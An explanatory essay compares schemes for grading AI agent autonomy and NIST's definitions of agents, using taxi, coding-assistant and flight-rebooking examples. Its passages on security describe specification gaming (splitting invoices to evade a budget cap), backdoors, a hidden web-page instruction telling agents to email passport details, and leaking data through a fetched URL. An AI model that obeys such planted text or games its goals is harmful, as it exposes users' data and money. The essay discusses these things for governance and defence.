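A driverless taxi might operate only in one district, which its company has mapped in detail. Passengers enter a destination on their phones. The taxi runs in dry weather, and if heavy rain starts, it pulls over and stops.

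A local driverless taxi is Level 4 under J3016, and IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2023) uses it as the example of that level. The system does all of the driving and reaches a safe stop without help, but only within its operational design domain. In ISO/IEC terms it is an AI agent with full automation, because it completes its mission of carrying passengers around the district without intervention. It would be autonomous only if it could, for example, start serving the next town or switch to delivering parcels without anyone deciding that it should. ALFUS would rate it high for human independence, modest for mission complexity and intermediate for environmental complexity, because it meets pedestrians and traffic but the roads rarely differ from the map.

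Two changes to the taxi service show how the frameworks differ. In the first, a remote worker sometimes advises the taxi on how to get round a blocked road but does not drive it. In the second, the company extends the service to snowy days.

| Framework | Original taxi | With remote advice | With snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Full automation | Arguably high automation | Full automation |
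| SAE J3016 | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| ALFUS | High independence, modest mission, medium environment | Somewhat lower independence | Higher environmental complexity |

The SAE level stays the same whether or not the taxi operates in snow, so it would not help a city decide whether to permit the service in those conditions. The city would need the description of the operational design domain and evidence that the taxi works there. ALFUS does at least account for the added difficulty of driving in snow.

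That advantage disappears if someone simply averages the ratings. In an invented example, evaluators give the taxi 3 out of 10 for mission complexity, 5 for environment and 9 for independence. They give 7, 9 and 1 to a rescue robot that an operator steers through a collapsed building. Both average about 5.7, though the taxi has no driver and the operator controls nearly every movement of the robot.

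### Software agents with and without boundaries

Much of this applies well to software with a clearly limited job. A company could restrict the booking agent to economy tickets on three airlines for under $900, and have it ask the traveller about anything else. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts J3016 in roughly this way. The conditions under which a policy is valid replace the taxi's district, and a return to an earlier stable state replaces the safe stop. At the model's third level, a system carries out less critical actions without continuous supervision and refers cases outside its domain to a person. The operator-to-observer scale that Staufer and colleagues borrowed for their index is older. It grades only the user's role and has no equivalent of the operational design domain.

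A driverless taxi's safe stop is harder to reproduce in an AI agent than its restriction to a district. A taxi stopped at the kerb is usually safe, but a booking agent that stops after cancelling the old ticket and before buying a new one leaves the traveller with no flight. If the agent has already bought a non-refundable ticket, it may be unable to undo the purchase. Before the agent takes each action, designers would have to check whether it can be undone.

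A more basic problem arises when an agent has no bounded domain. Even Level 5 covers a single task, driving on roads, under conditions that human drivers can manage. An agent that can use any website and run any code has no comparable task. Its developer cannot list the conditions it was designed for, so nobody can tell when it is operating outside them. *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, a control theory paper, formally defines a system as autonomous only with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties under which it can achieve them. If nobody has specified either set, calling the agent "highly autonomous" is an incomplete claim.

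The ISO/IEC test also has the odd result that the more broadly a company declares its agent's intended domain, the harder it is for the agent to count as autonomous by moving outside it. If the declared domain is "any task on a computer", the agent can hardly leave it by using a computer. A product intended only for booking flights that began trading shares would come closer to the definition of autonomy than a general one that did both.

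Directive 3000.09 suggests a way to draft rules that rely less on boundaries. A rule could cover any agent that can make payments, delete records or sign contracts without further approval, wherever it operates. However, the drafters would have to name these functions in advance, and an agent that can write and run its own code may find a way to move money without using anything labelled "payment".

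## Levels of autonomy defined by the person's role

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank graded automation by how much it leaves for a person to do. They devised their ten-level scale for controlling undersea equipment from a distance, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a paper on ranking companies' in-house agents by risk. At level 1 the person does everything until handing the job to a computer to carry out. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person time to stop the action, and at level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. Current scales for AI agents have fewer levels, but most still define them by what the person does.

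### A coding assistant by day and overnight

Coding assistants are a good way to compare these scales because a user can change how closely to supervise one in a few seconds.

Suppose a travel company's refund software occasionally pays a customer twice. A developer asks a coding assistant to fix the problem. The assistant can read and edit the company's code, write new programs, and run them. In the afternoon, it asks for approval before every command. In the evening, the developer turns approvals off and goes home, leaving the assistant to work overnight on a copy of the code. It now stops only if it needs something it can't get without the developer, such as a password. In the morning, the developer reads the log and decides whether to use the fix.

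The model and the tools are the same all day. Only the developer's part in the work changes.

### From operator to observer

The operator-to-observer scale that Staufer and colleagues borrowed for their index comes from three researchers at the University of Washington. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They illustrate their five levels with one agent, one set of tools and one request, for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. The levels differ only in the user's role:

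1. Operator. The user plans and does the work, and the agent helps on demand. It might suggest search terms when the user opens a browser, or summarise a report at the click of a button.
2. Collaborator. The user and the agent share the planning and work in parallel. The user might hand over the reading but keep the data analysis, and can take over any of the agent's work at any time.
3. Consultant. The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise, such as which literature to explore further. The user can pause it and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over.
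4. Approver. The agent displays its plan without asking for comments. It contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a login or wants consent for an action with serious consequences.
5. Observer. The agent does everything and finds its own way round obstacles. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't give it any other instruction.

They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from decisions about capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can have high autonomy if it is left alone with a simple task. They distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator, but does thousands of sums in the background without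 supervision, has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

The refund example supports the claim because changing one setting changed the assistant's autonomy but not its abilities. The separation has a practical limit, since a sensible person would not leave an assistant that often breaks working code to run overnight. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy and deny only that one determines the other.

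On this scale, the overnight assistant is at level 4, because it stops when it needs a password. It would reach level 5 if it worked around every obstacle and the developer had no way to redirect it.

The developer's afternoon is hard to rate because the scale combines who does the planning with how often the person must consent. These often change together, but here they don't. Asking before every command is closer to level 1 (operator), where an agent may suggest actions but doesn't carry them out until the user agrees. At level 4 (approver), the agent needs the user only for obstacles and consequential actions. But the developer isn't doing an operator's job, because the assistant decides where to look for the bug and what to try next, and the developer mostly clicks "yes".

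The names of the levels can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, presents this scale alongside an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, which names its levels after the AI's role instead of the user's. Its level 2 is "AI as a consultant", which does substantial work but only when a person calls on it, and its level 3 is "AI as a collaborator". Feng and colleagues call the user a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. A buyer who orders a "consultant-level" agent could therefore get one that waits for instructions or one that runs the whole project. Feng and colleagues also classify OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser on its user's behalf, as a level 2 agent, although "operator" is their name for the user at level 1.

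### The OECD's four grades

The OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems has a shorter scale, which grades what it calls "action autonomy" by the consent that a system needs before it acts:

- None, or "human support": the system cannot act on its output, and a person uses the output or ignores it.
- Low, or "human-in-the-loop": the system acts if a person agrees.
- Medium, or "human-on-the-loop": the system acts unless a person vetoes it.
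- High, or "human-out-of-the-loop": the system acts without human involvement.

These grades don't depend on planning, which makes them easier to apply. The chatbot that suggested a route to Lisbon has no action autonomy. The coding assistant has low action autonomy in the afternoon, because it needs approval for each command.

The assistant's grade overnight depends on whether an unused veto counts. The developer could log in at three in the morning and stop the assistant, which suggests a medium grade. But the developer is asleep, so in practice nobody can veto anything. A company that wants to describe its product favourably will choose "medium", and a critic will find little in the definition to dispute that choice.

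The grade also depends on the action. The assistant runs hundreds of commands overnight without anyone's approval, but its fix reaches customers only if the developer accepts it in the morning. It therefore has high or medium action autonomy in running tests and low action autonomy in changing the refund software that the company uses, which is what customers mainly care about.

### Who controls the program

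Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, also proposed a five-level scale. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and their levels depend on how much of a program's course the model controls:

| Level | What the model's output does |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond supplying text, which the program might print |
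| Router | Selects one of several paths that a programmer wrote |
| Tool call | Selects a function to run and the inputs for it |
| Multi-step agent | Decides which step comes next and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | Supplies new code, which the system then runs |

Mitchell and colleagues write that users provide less input and developers less code at each higher level. Both tendencies are plausible, but the descriptions of the levels don't imply either one. The Lisbon booking agent is a multi-step agent whether or not the traveller has to confirm the payment. A program that checks fares for months with a fixed set of tools and no supervision could also be a multi-step agent, although Feng and colleagues might place it at level 5.

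The coding assistant writes and runs programs, so it is fully autonomous according to the table, even in the afternoon, when the developer approves every command. Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". An approval requirement is surely such a constraint, so the assistant is semi-autonomous in the afternoon by that definition. It may also be semi-autonomous overnight if the company has isolated the assistant's copy of the code from everything else.

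The choice between these readings matters because Mitchell and colleagues think nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Under the table's definition, they oppose an ordinary kind of programming tool, while under the narrower definition they oppose removing the limits on such tools, which is much easier to defend. *Defining AI Agents* repeats a claim that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet, which could only be true under something like the narrower definition.

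### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They sorted the promised benefits and the risks under 14 values, including accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety, and then considered how each changes as a system moves up their scale.

Greater autonomy brings both benefits and risks for some of these values. For example, an accurate agent that can do more kinds of task saves its user more time, but an inaccurate one leaves tangled errors that take longer to fix. They conclude that the risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy.

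They give two main reasons. The first is that errors accumulate. A mistake by a simple processor produces wrong text. The same mistake in a tool call can lead to the wrong tool, and in a multi-step agent each later step may build on it. The second is that an agent that can write and run its own code can open security holes its developers never foresaw. At the lower four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders.

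They also cite a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations. People then compared different warning systems and discovered the error.

The point about code is the strongest part of the argument. It identifies a real difference between the top level and the ones below it, and explains why ordinary safeguards might stop working at the top. But it concerns what an agent has permission to run, which a developer can limit without watching the agent. The missile example supports a different safeguard, a human check before an irreversible decision. A system in which software did all the analysis and a person only gave final approval would have had that check.

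The evidence is also mostly conceptual. Mitchell and colleagues reason from known weaknesses of language models and other people's accounts of agents. They don't compare how much harm systems at different levels have caused. Their claim that risk rises with autonomy is best read as a well-supported expectation about otherwise similar systems. It doesn't mean that every multi-step agent is more dangerous than every router, since a router that decides which emergency calls get an ambulance could kill someone.

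Mitchell and colleagues answer two opposing views. Some people see no need to grade agents, and they reply that the lack of grades has caused confusion about what an agent is. Others want full autonomy because it might help explain human intelligence, offset human error or form part of an artificial general intelligence that could tackle problems like climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even such a system should remain under some human control. This puts the burden on people who think human control would cancel the benefits to say which benefits require giving it up completely, though it doesn't fully refute them.

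Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they allow two exceptions. The first is when the information is so complex that a person's involvement demonstrably makes the result worse. The second is when the agent works in a closed environment, where its actions cannot affect the outside world. An overnight assistant working on a sealed copy of the code would fit the second exception, and Mitchell and colleagues' phrase about predefined constraints might well permit it too. The two papers therefore probably disagree less than the title of Mitchell and colleagues' paper suggests.

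### How much of Anthropic's research Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development its Claude models perform. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it wants to give the public a view of how quickly AI is building its own successors. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, set out in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026):

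- 0: People do not use AI for the task, or it adds nothing.
- 1: AI is occasionally convenient, for instance for looking something up.
- 2: AI assists and speeds up parts of the task, but a person does most of the driving and reviews everything.
- 3: AI collaborates, doing large parts of the task under close direction.
- 4: AI leads, completing most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs.
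- 5: AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

Epoch AI applied these ratings to more than sixty research tasks, such as watching a training run for faults, and called the ratings "quite subjective". Rating each task has an advantage over rating a whole product, because an assistant might lead in writing code for experiments but add almost nothing to the choice of which experiments to run.

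Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic based the figures on internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work carries its own risk.

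The refund repair is probably at level 4 both in the afternoon and overnight, because the assistant does most of the work from a general request and the developer approves the result. The afternoon repair would arguably be at level 3 if the developer directed the assistant closely, which takes more than clicking "yes" before each command.

So the rise from under 1% to 26% is evidence that Claude does a larger part of more tasks, if the ratings are sound, but it is weak evidence of how many of Claude's individual actions a person approves. Anthropic reports on oversight separately. About 30,000 of its agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, and monitoring software checked every action before it took place. The software blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A different system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000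 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person.

None of the scales accounts for this kind of supervisor. An agent whose every action passes through an automated check gets the same level as one with no automated checks, provided people have the same role in both cases.

### The ratings side by side

| Scale | Afternoon, with each command approved | Overnight, without approvals |
|---|---|---|
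| Sheridan and Verplank | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| OECD | Low | Medium or high |
| Feng and colleagues | 1 or 4 of 5, depending on whether consent or planning counts | 4 of 5 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fully autonomous by the table, semi-autonomous by the text | Fully autonomous, unless the sealed copy counts as a constraint |
| Epoch AI | 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 | 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 |

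The change at six o'clock clearly alters the rating on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and on the OECD's, because both grade consent directly. The other scales might give the same rating before and after. All the scales rate extreme cases similarly. A tool that only suggests a line of code ranks near the bottom, and a system that finds a problem, writes a fix and releases it with nobody involved ranks at or near the top. Most products on sale fall between these extremes, where the scales give different ratings.

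The developer's assistant could also move through four levels of Feng and colleagues' scale in about three hours. It first completes lines of code as the developer types (level 1), then drafts a plan and the developer rewrites half of it (level 2). Next it asks which of two fixes the accounts department would prefer (level 3), and later it runs tests on its own and asks only before it deletes a file (level 4). Feng and colleagues deal with this variation by certifying the highest level at which an agent may operate. That works as a limit but gives little information about ordinary use, since a product with a maximum of 4 might spend nearly all its time at level 1.

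Their definition of a user causes a different problem, because a user is whoever issued the initial request, and that can be another AI agent. If a planning agent gives the coding assistant detailed orders and approves each of its commands, the assistant is at level 1, the lowest level of autonomy, even if no person is involved. A safety officer who saw only the assistant's level could wrongly conclude that a person was closely supervising it. Somebody would have to rate the planning agent, or the two together, to find out what a person still does.

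### Autonomy certificates

Levels still have good practical uses. A manager can understand "the agent asks before consequential actions" without knowing anything about the underlying model. Designers can also set a level directly by adding or removing an approval step, whereas nobody can adjust a model's judgment so precisely. A level is also short enough to put in a contract. For example, a bank could require its software suppliers to keep coding assistants at level 3 or below when they work on payment systems. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites SAE's driving levels as proof that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice.

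Feng and colleagues propose to build on these advantages with autonomy certificates. A certificate is a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and operating environment. The process has four steps:

1. The developer sends a working version of the agent to an independent body, which might be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company.
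2. The developer also submits an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which argue that a system is safe in a particular setting.
3. The independent body runs its own private tests.
4. If the agent passes, the body issues the certificate, which the developer stores with the agent so that other developers and agents can read it. If it fails, the developer can revise the agent or the case and try again.

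The certificate would help auditors decide what to examine. They might concentrate on long-term planning for an agent certified at level 4 or 5, and on whether the agent asks for help at the right moments for one at level 2 or 3. The certificate could also help people who combine agents from several companies. A group of only level 1 agents would do nothing until it received instructions, while a group of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that it would be hard to steer or audit.

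Because a certificate covers a specific setup, a new tool or environment can invalidate it, and the developer must then apply for renewal. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor updates. These rules would be hard to apply to a capable coding assistant, which may install new software or write itself a small tool several times a night. It is not obvious which of these changes should count, and if they all did, the developer would have to renew the certificate several times a night.

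Testing is even harder. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI agent can help the agent being tested. The tester first lets the agent work alone, then gradually increases the help until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed.

Suppose the required success rate is 80%, and a coding assistant fixes 60% of bugs alone, 65% with approvals and 85% with advice. It gets level 3. If its maker then installs a better model that fixes 82% alone, the assistant moves to level 5, even though it asks for permission as often as before. The test has mostly measured capability, which Feng and colleagues set out to keep separate from autonomy. Worse, the weaker version gets the more reassuring label, even though its user could still leave it running all night with nobody to catch the 40% of attempts that fail.

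They state a better principle in the same passage, that an evaluation should measure how much involvement an agent requests. A test based on this principle could lead the assistant to a command that deletes customer records and check whether it asks before running it. The test would have to be repeated many times, since an agent that asks nine times out of ten does not reliably leave the decision to its user.

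### Permissions and stakes

The main objection to levels is that a single number doesn't show what an agent has permission to do or how much damage it could cause. A second overnight assistant might be identical to the first except that it works on the live refund system and holds the password to the company's bank account. Both would be at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, but a mistake by the first would waste a night's computing, while the second could send out thousands of duplicate refunds before the developer wakes up.

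Feng and colleagues reply to this by treating autonomy and agency as separate levers for governing agents, with the second assistant's access to the bank belonging to agency. Their certificate is also valid only for specified tools and a specified environment, so a certificate for the copied code would not cover the live system. This is a fair answer for anyone who reads the whole certificate, but it helps less when a salesperson shortens the certificate to "certified level 4", as usually happens with ratings designed to be simple.

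Feng and colleagues also give an example in which the level makes little difference to the risk. Some AI companies' safety frameworks treat an agent as more dangerous if it can complete a risky task, such as earning its own revenue, without human help. A level 5 agent might pass that test while a level 4 agent fails because it stops to ask for approval. But if any user would give that approval with one click, the two agents pose similar risks. Feng and colleagues use the example to argue for assessing degrees of autonomy instead of just success or failure. The example also shows that a regulator may learn very little from a difference of one level.

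Mitchell and colleagues don't rely on their scale alone either. They list other ways agents vary, including where they can operate, how many subjects they cover and how freely they exchange information with other programs. They warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it, which they treat as a risk of flexibility, meaning the range of tools and systems an agent can use. Their judgment of semi-autonomous systems depends on the complexity of the task and the kind of human involvement as well as the degree of autonomy.

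Other people will use the scales less carefully. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and adds that higher levels require "correspondingly more rigorous governance controls". On its own, that rule would put the unsupervised calculator under stricter controls than an assistant that can empty a bank account but asks for approval first.

Singapore's guidance on agents treats an agent's autonomy separately from people's responsibility for it. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 for organisations that deploy agents there. The framework advises them to choose suitable uses for agents and to limit the agents' autonomy and access to tools and data, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore debuts agentic AI governance framework to manage growing risks* (2026). Baker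 McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four main concerns as bounding risks in advance, making humans "meaningfully accountable", technical controls, and the responsibility of end users.

The authority also warns of automation bias, in which people trust a system too much because it has worked well before, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore agentic AI framework*. Feng and colleagues raise a similar worry about approvers who stop reading what they approve. If the developer has approved two hundred commands without finding a mistake, the next one will probably get less attention than the first. The assistant's level stays the same, because the scales grade the role a designer gives a person, not how well the person performs it. Removing the bank password from an assistant that doesn't need it would protect the company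 even if the developer had stopped paying attention.

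## Agents defined as models joined to tools

Some definitions classify AI systems by how developers built them and what they can change, rather than by what their users do. These definitions separate an assistant that can empty a bank account from one that can only read web pages, even if both ask their users for approval equally often. In January 2026, NIST published an influential definition of this kind in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which invited public comment on how to secure AI agents. It describes an AI agent system as "at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software" that gives the model tools "to take a range of discretionary actions".

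### What NIST's January notice covers

According to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*, the invitation came from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. The invitation imposed no duties. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 substantive replies.

A generative model produces content such as text or code. NIST does not define "discretionary", but it most naturally means that the model's output determines which action the software takes. A system can also contain several sub-agents and software that coordinates them. For example, one sub-agent might search for fares while another handles payments.

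NIST adds that these systems are "capable of planning and taking autonomous actions" that affect real systems or environments, and that companies can deploy them with little or no human oversight. This describes what a system can do, so a supervised system can still qualify. A coding assistant, for example, is an agent whether or not it asks a developer to approve every command.

NIST then narrowed its request to agent systems that can affect external state, which it describes as "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". Buying a ticket would count, for example. This limit applies only to the request, not to NIST's description of an agent. A research assistant that chooses its own searches but can only read the results has all the components of an agent, though it probably falls outside the request.

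The notice also sets aside three subjects unless they directly affect the security of agents:

- the general security of generative AI;
- chatbots and retrieval-augmented generation systems "that are not orchestrated to act autonomously";
- the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. An airline might use it to answer baggage questions from its own rulebook. The software searches for documents every time, and the model only writes the answer.

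The words "not orchestrated to act autonomously" matter because many agents look like chatbots. Booked AI's customers arrange their flights in a conversation, but the software can also buy tickets. FedScoop distinguishes agentic AI systems, which complete tasks autonomously, from chatbots, which work by interacting with a user. Booked AI's product does both, so it can't be classified by that distinction, but it can be classified by NIST's test, which depends on the connected tools.

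NIST made the third exclusion because its request was about protecting agents and the people who rely on them, not about criminals who use agents to attack others. A criminal's hacking agent is still an agent, since it has a model and tools and affects the outside world.

### Why a security agency looks at the parts

NIST's description fits its purpose. Agents share many weaknesses with ordinary software, such as faulty login systems, and NIST had no need to ask about those again. It wanted to hear about risks that come from putting a machine learning model inside the software. It groups these under three headings:

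1. Attackers can tamper with the data a model learns from or with what it reads while running.
2. Someone can deliberately plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.
3. A model that nobody has tampered with can still cause harm, for instance through specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal terms of a goal while defeating its purpose. A booking agent told to keep every invoice under $900 might split a $1,400 trip into two invoices.

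The first group includes hijacking. A hotel's web page might contain a line, in white text on a white background, that tells AI systems to email the guest's passport details to a certain address. A chatbot without tools might write something odd after reading it, but a booking agent with an email tool might send the details. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* says that the distinctive risks of agents arise from "combining AI model outputs with the functionality of software systems".

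A script that buys a concert ticket at nine in the morning spends money without supervision, but it is not an agent under NIST's definition because it contains no model. Nobody can therefore make it buy something else by giving it instructions in ordinary language.

### One cancelled flight, handled two ways

"Discretionary" is the hardest word to apply in NIST's description. Anthropic's advice to developers helps explain it by distinguishing workflows, where a programmer chooses the next step, from agents, where the model does.

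Suppose an airline cancels the traveller's flight to Lisbon. The traveller writes to a travel company: "I need to be there by Saturday evening for a wedding, and I can't spend more than $900." The company could build its rebooking service as a workflow:

1. The program sends the message to a model, which picks out the destination, the deadline and the budget.
2. The program searches for flights from Chicago to Lisbon that arrive before the deadline.
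3. The program removes any flight over $900 and sends the rest to the model, which picks the one that best suits the message.
4. The program books that flight, and the model writes a confirmation.

If no flight is left at step 3, the program passes the traveller to a member of staff, because a programmer wrote that instruction.

The company could instead build an agent:

1. The scaffold sends the model the message and a list of tools. They look up a booking, search for flights, book, cancel, and transfer a customer to staff.
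2. The model outputs a request to look up the old booking, and the scaffold returns the details.
3. The model outputs a search for flights from Chicago. Every seat costs more than $900.
4. The model outputs a search for flights from Milwaukee, about 90 miles away, which nobody had mentioned. There is a seat for $780.
5. The model outputs a booking for that seat. It could equally have output a question to the traveller or a transfer to staff.

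The model exercises judgment in both versions. In the workflow, it interprets the message and chooses a flight, and if it misreads the deadline as the following Saturday, the traveller misses the wedding. But the workflow can only buy one ticket from Chicago to Lisbon for under $900. In the agent, the model also chooses which tool to run next, what inputs to give it, and when to stop. This let the agent find Milwaukee, but it could also let an agent cancel the old ticket before finding a new one.

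The first version is clearly a workflow under Anthropic's test, but NIST's wording leaves some doubt about whether it is an agent. The model has some discretion because it chooses between five flights, and its choice leads to a payment. However, it has no tools of its own, since the program books a flight whatever the model outputs at step 3. Not counting the system as an agent seems closer to the phrase "a range of discretionary actions", but would exclude a system with a smaller version of the same security problem. An instruction hidden in a flight's description could still steer the model towards the wrong ticket.

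Developers can also combine the two designs. The company could keep the four-step workflow but replace the search in step 2 with a small agent that tries nearby airports, while the program still controls the payment. Under Anthropic's test, the search would be an agent and the service as a whole would be a workflow, so the company could truthfully use either word in its brochure.

The table applies the two parts of NIST's approach to these systems.

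| System | Does a model choose among actions? | Can it change external state? | Within NIST's January request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | No | No | No |
| Baggage helper that always searches the rulebook first | No | No | No |
| Research assistant with read-only tools | Yes | Apparently not | Probably not |
| Rebooking workflow | Only which flight | Yes | Unclear |
| Rebooking agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
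| Concert-ticket script | No model | Yes | No |

### Lasting changes and the edge of the system

The external-state column looks easier to fill in than the other, since a booking either exists or doesn't, though some cases are harder.

Whether an agent changes external state depends on where the agent system ends, which can be hard to determine. An agent that saves notes for its own later use changes only itself. But if a second agent reads the notes and buys a ticket because of them, the notes have had an outside effect, even though the two agents may be sub-agents of one system. Similarly, a coding assistant that works overnight on a copy of a company's refund software changes external state if the copy counts as part of the company's files, but not if it counts as part of the agent system.

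Reading can also have a lasting effect. To fetch a web page, software sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and an address can contain almost any text. A hijacked research assistant could request a page from an attacker's site and include the user's passport number in the address. The assistant has only "read" something, but the attacker now has the number and will keep it. This is a persistent outside change on a sensible reading of NIST's phrase, but a company that sorted its tools by name into "read" and "write" would miss it. The research assistant's entry in the table is only "apparently not" because of this possibility.

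Temporary actions can matter too. If an agent holds the last cheap seat for 15 minutes and then releases it, the airline's records return to their previous state, but another customer may have bought a more expensive ticket in the meantime.

The test is still useful for most tools that people worry about, such as those that make payments, delete data or message strangers, because their external effects are obvious. But somebody has to draw the system's boundary before applying the test, and the company that sells the system has some interest in drawing it widely.

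### How NIST's wording changed by October

NIST's descriptions of agents differ between documents. In February 2026 it launched a programme to encourage technical standards for agents. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) refers to "agents capable of autonomous actions", which NIST hopes will function securely "on behalf of users", but it doesn't mention models or tools. The January description did not include acting on behalf of users. If that were the only test, the concert-ticket script would count as an agent.

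In October, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect US networks. The document's formal definition covers systems that can take in information from their surroundings and act there "autonomously" to reach a specified goal. It then repeats the January wording about a model, scaffolding, tools and discretionary actions almost unchanged, but puts "typically" in front of it.

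That one word changes the test from a system's components to its behaviour. For example, a share-trading program might use a model trained only to predict prices, receive market data and place orders by itself, with profit as its specified goal. It wouldn't be an agent under the January description, because it contains no generative model. It could be one under the October definition, which treats a generative model as typical but not required.

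The October definition also omits any requirement that an agent affect the real world. This suits guidance for organisations that train and test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, because such tests often take place in closed environments designed to keep an agent from changing anything outside. If the agencies had kept the requirement from the January definition, a company could have argued that the guidance did not cover an agent in a sealed test until it escaped.

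The four sets of wording compare as follows.

| Text | Who chooses the next step | Tools | Acting for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's advice to developers | The model, and this is the test | Assumed, in workflows as well | Not part of the test |
| NIST, January 2026 | Implied by "discretionary" | Required | Absent |
| NIST, February 2026 | Absent | Absent | Mentioned as an aim |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Implied by "autonomously" and "discretionary" | Typical | Absent, but the goal must be specified |

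A product that meets one of these descriptions may not meet the others. The rebooking workflow acts on a traveller's behalf and uses tools, but Anthropic would not call it an agent.

### "SI agents" and the order behind the name

The October document defines "SI agents", where SI stands for super intelligence, and never uses the phrase "AI agent". NIST's centre has apparently changed its name too, since the document lists the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence as an author.

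The change comes from the White House's September executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*, the order says the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities." It also says the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term in any applicable setting. In a fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the White House objects to "artificial intelligence" because it suggests merely imitating or automating human thought. Trump himself said the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

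The order left the meaning unchanged, so an SI agent need not be smarter than an AI agent. But Business Today points out that AI researchers usually use "super intelligence" to mean a theoretical future system that surpasses people in every field. A reader who doesn't know about the order could easily think guidance on "SI agents" is about machines that nobody has built. The guidance could apply to a travel company that trains a booking agent, if the agent is capable enough.

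Arnold & Porter note that the order has no penalties and places no obligations on private parties, although Trump posted in October that the White House considers anyone who still uses "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". Agencies also don't have to rewrite older documents, so NIST's January notice can keep its title, and anyone looking for US government guidance on agents now has to search for both names. Mondaq warns of a wider problem if federal terms diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance rules.

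Only an SI system can be an SI agent. If Congress defined SI more narrowly than AI is defined now, the October guidance could therefore stop covering some simple agents, even if its text stayed the same.

NIST's other main document on agents, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Maia Hamin and four co-authors, is a draft published on 9 November 2026 as Special Publication 2400-102. It sorts attacks on these systems by the type of machine learning, the stage of a system's life, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It succeeds a series that had "AI" in its catalogue number. The summary of the previous edition, NIST (2025), refers to the life cycle of "AI systems". The new summary changes this to "SI systems" but keeps the term "machine learning".

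According to the bulletin announcing it (NIST, 2026), the draft focuses on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" and includes a new index of those attacks. The bulletin doesn't define the phrase. The October definition is the best guide to what NIST means by it, although the draft has its own glossary. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December and may still revise the text.

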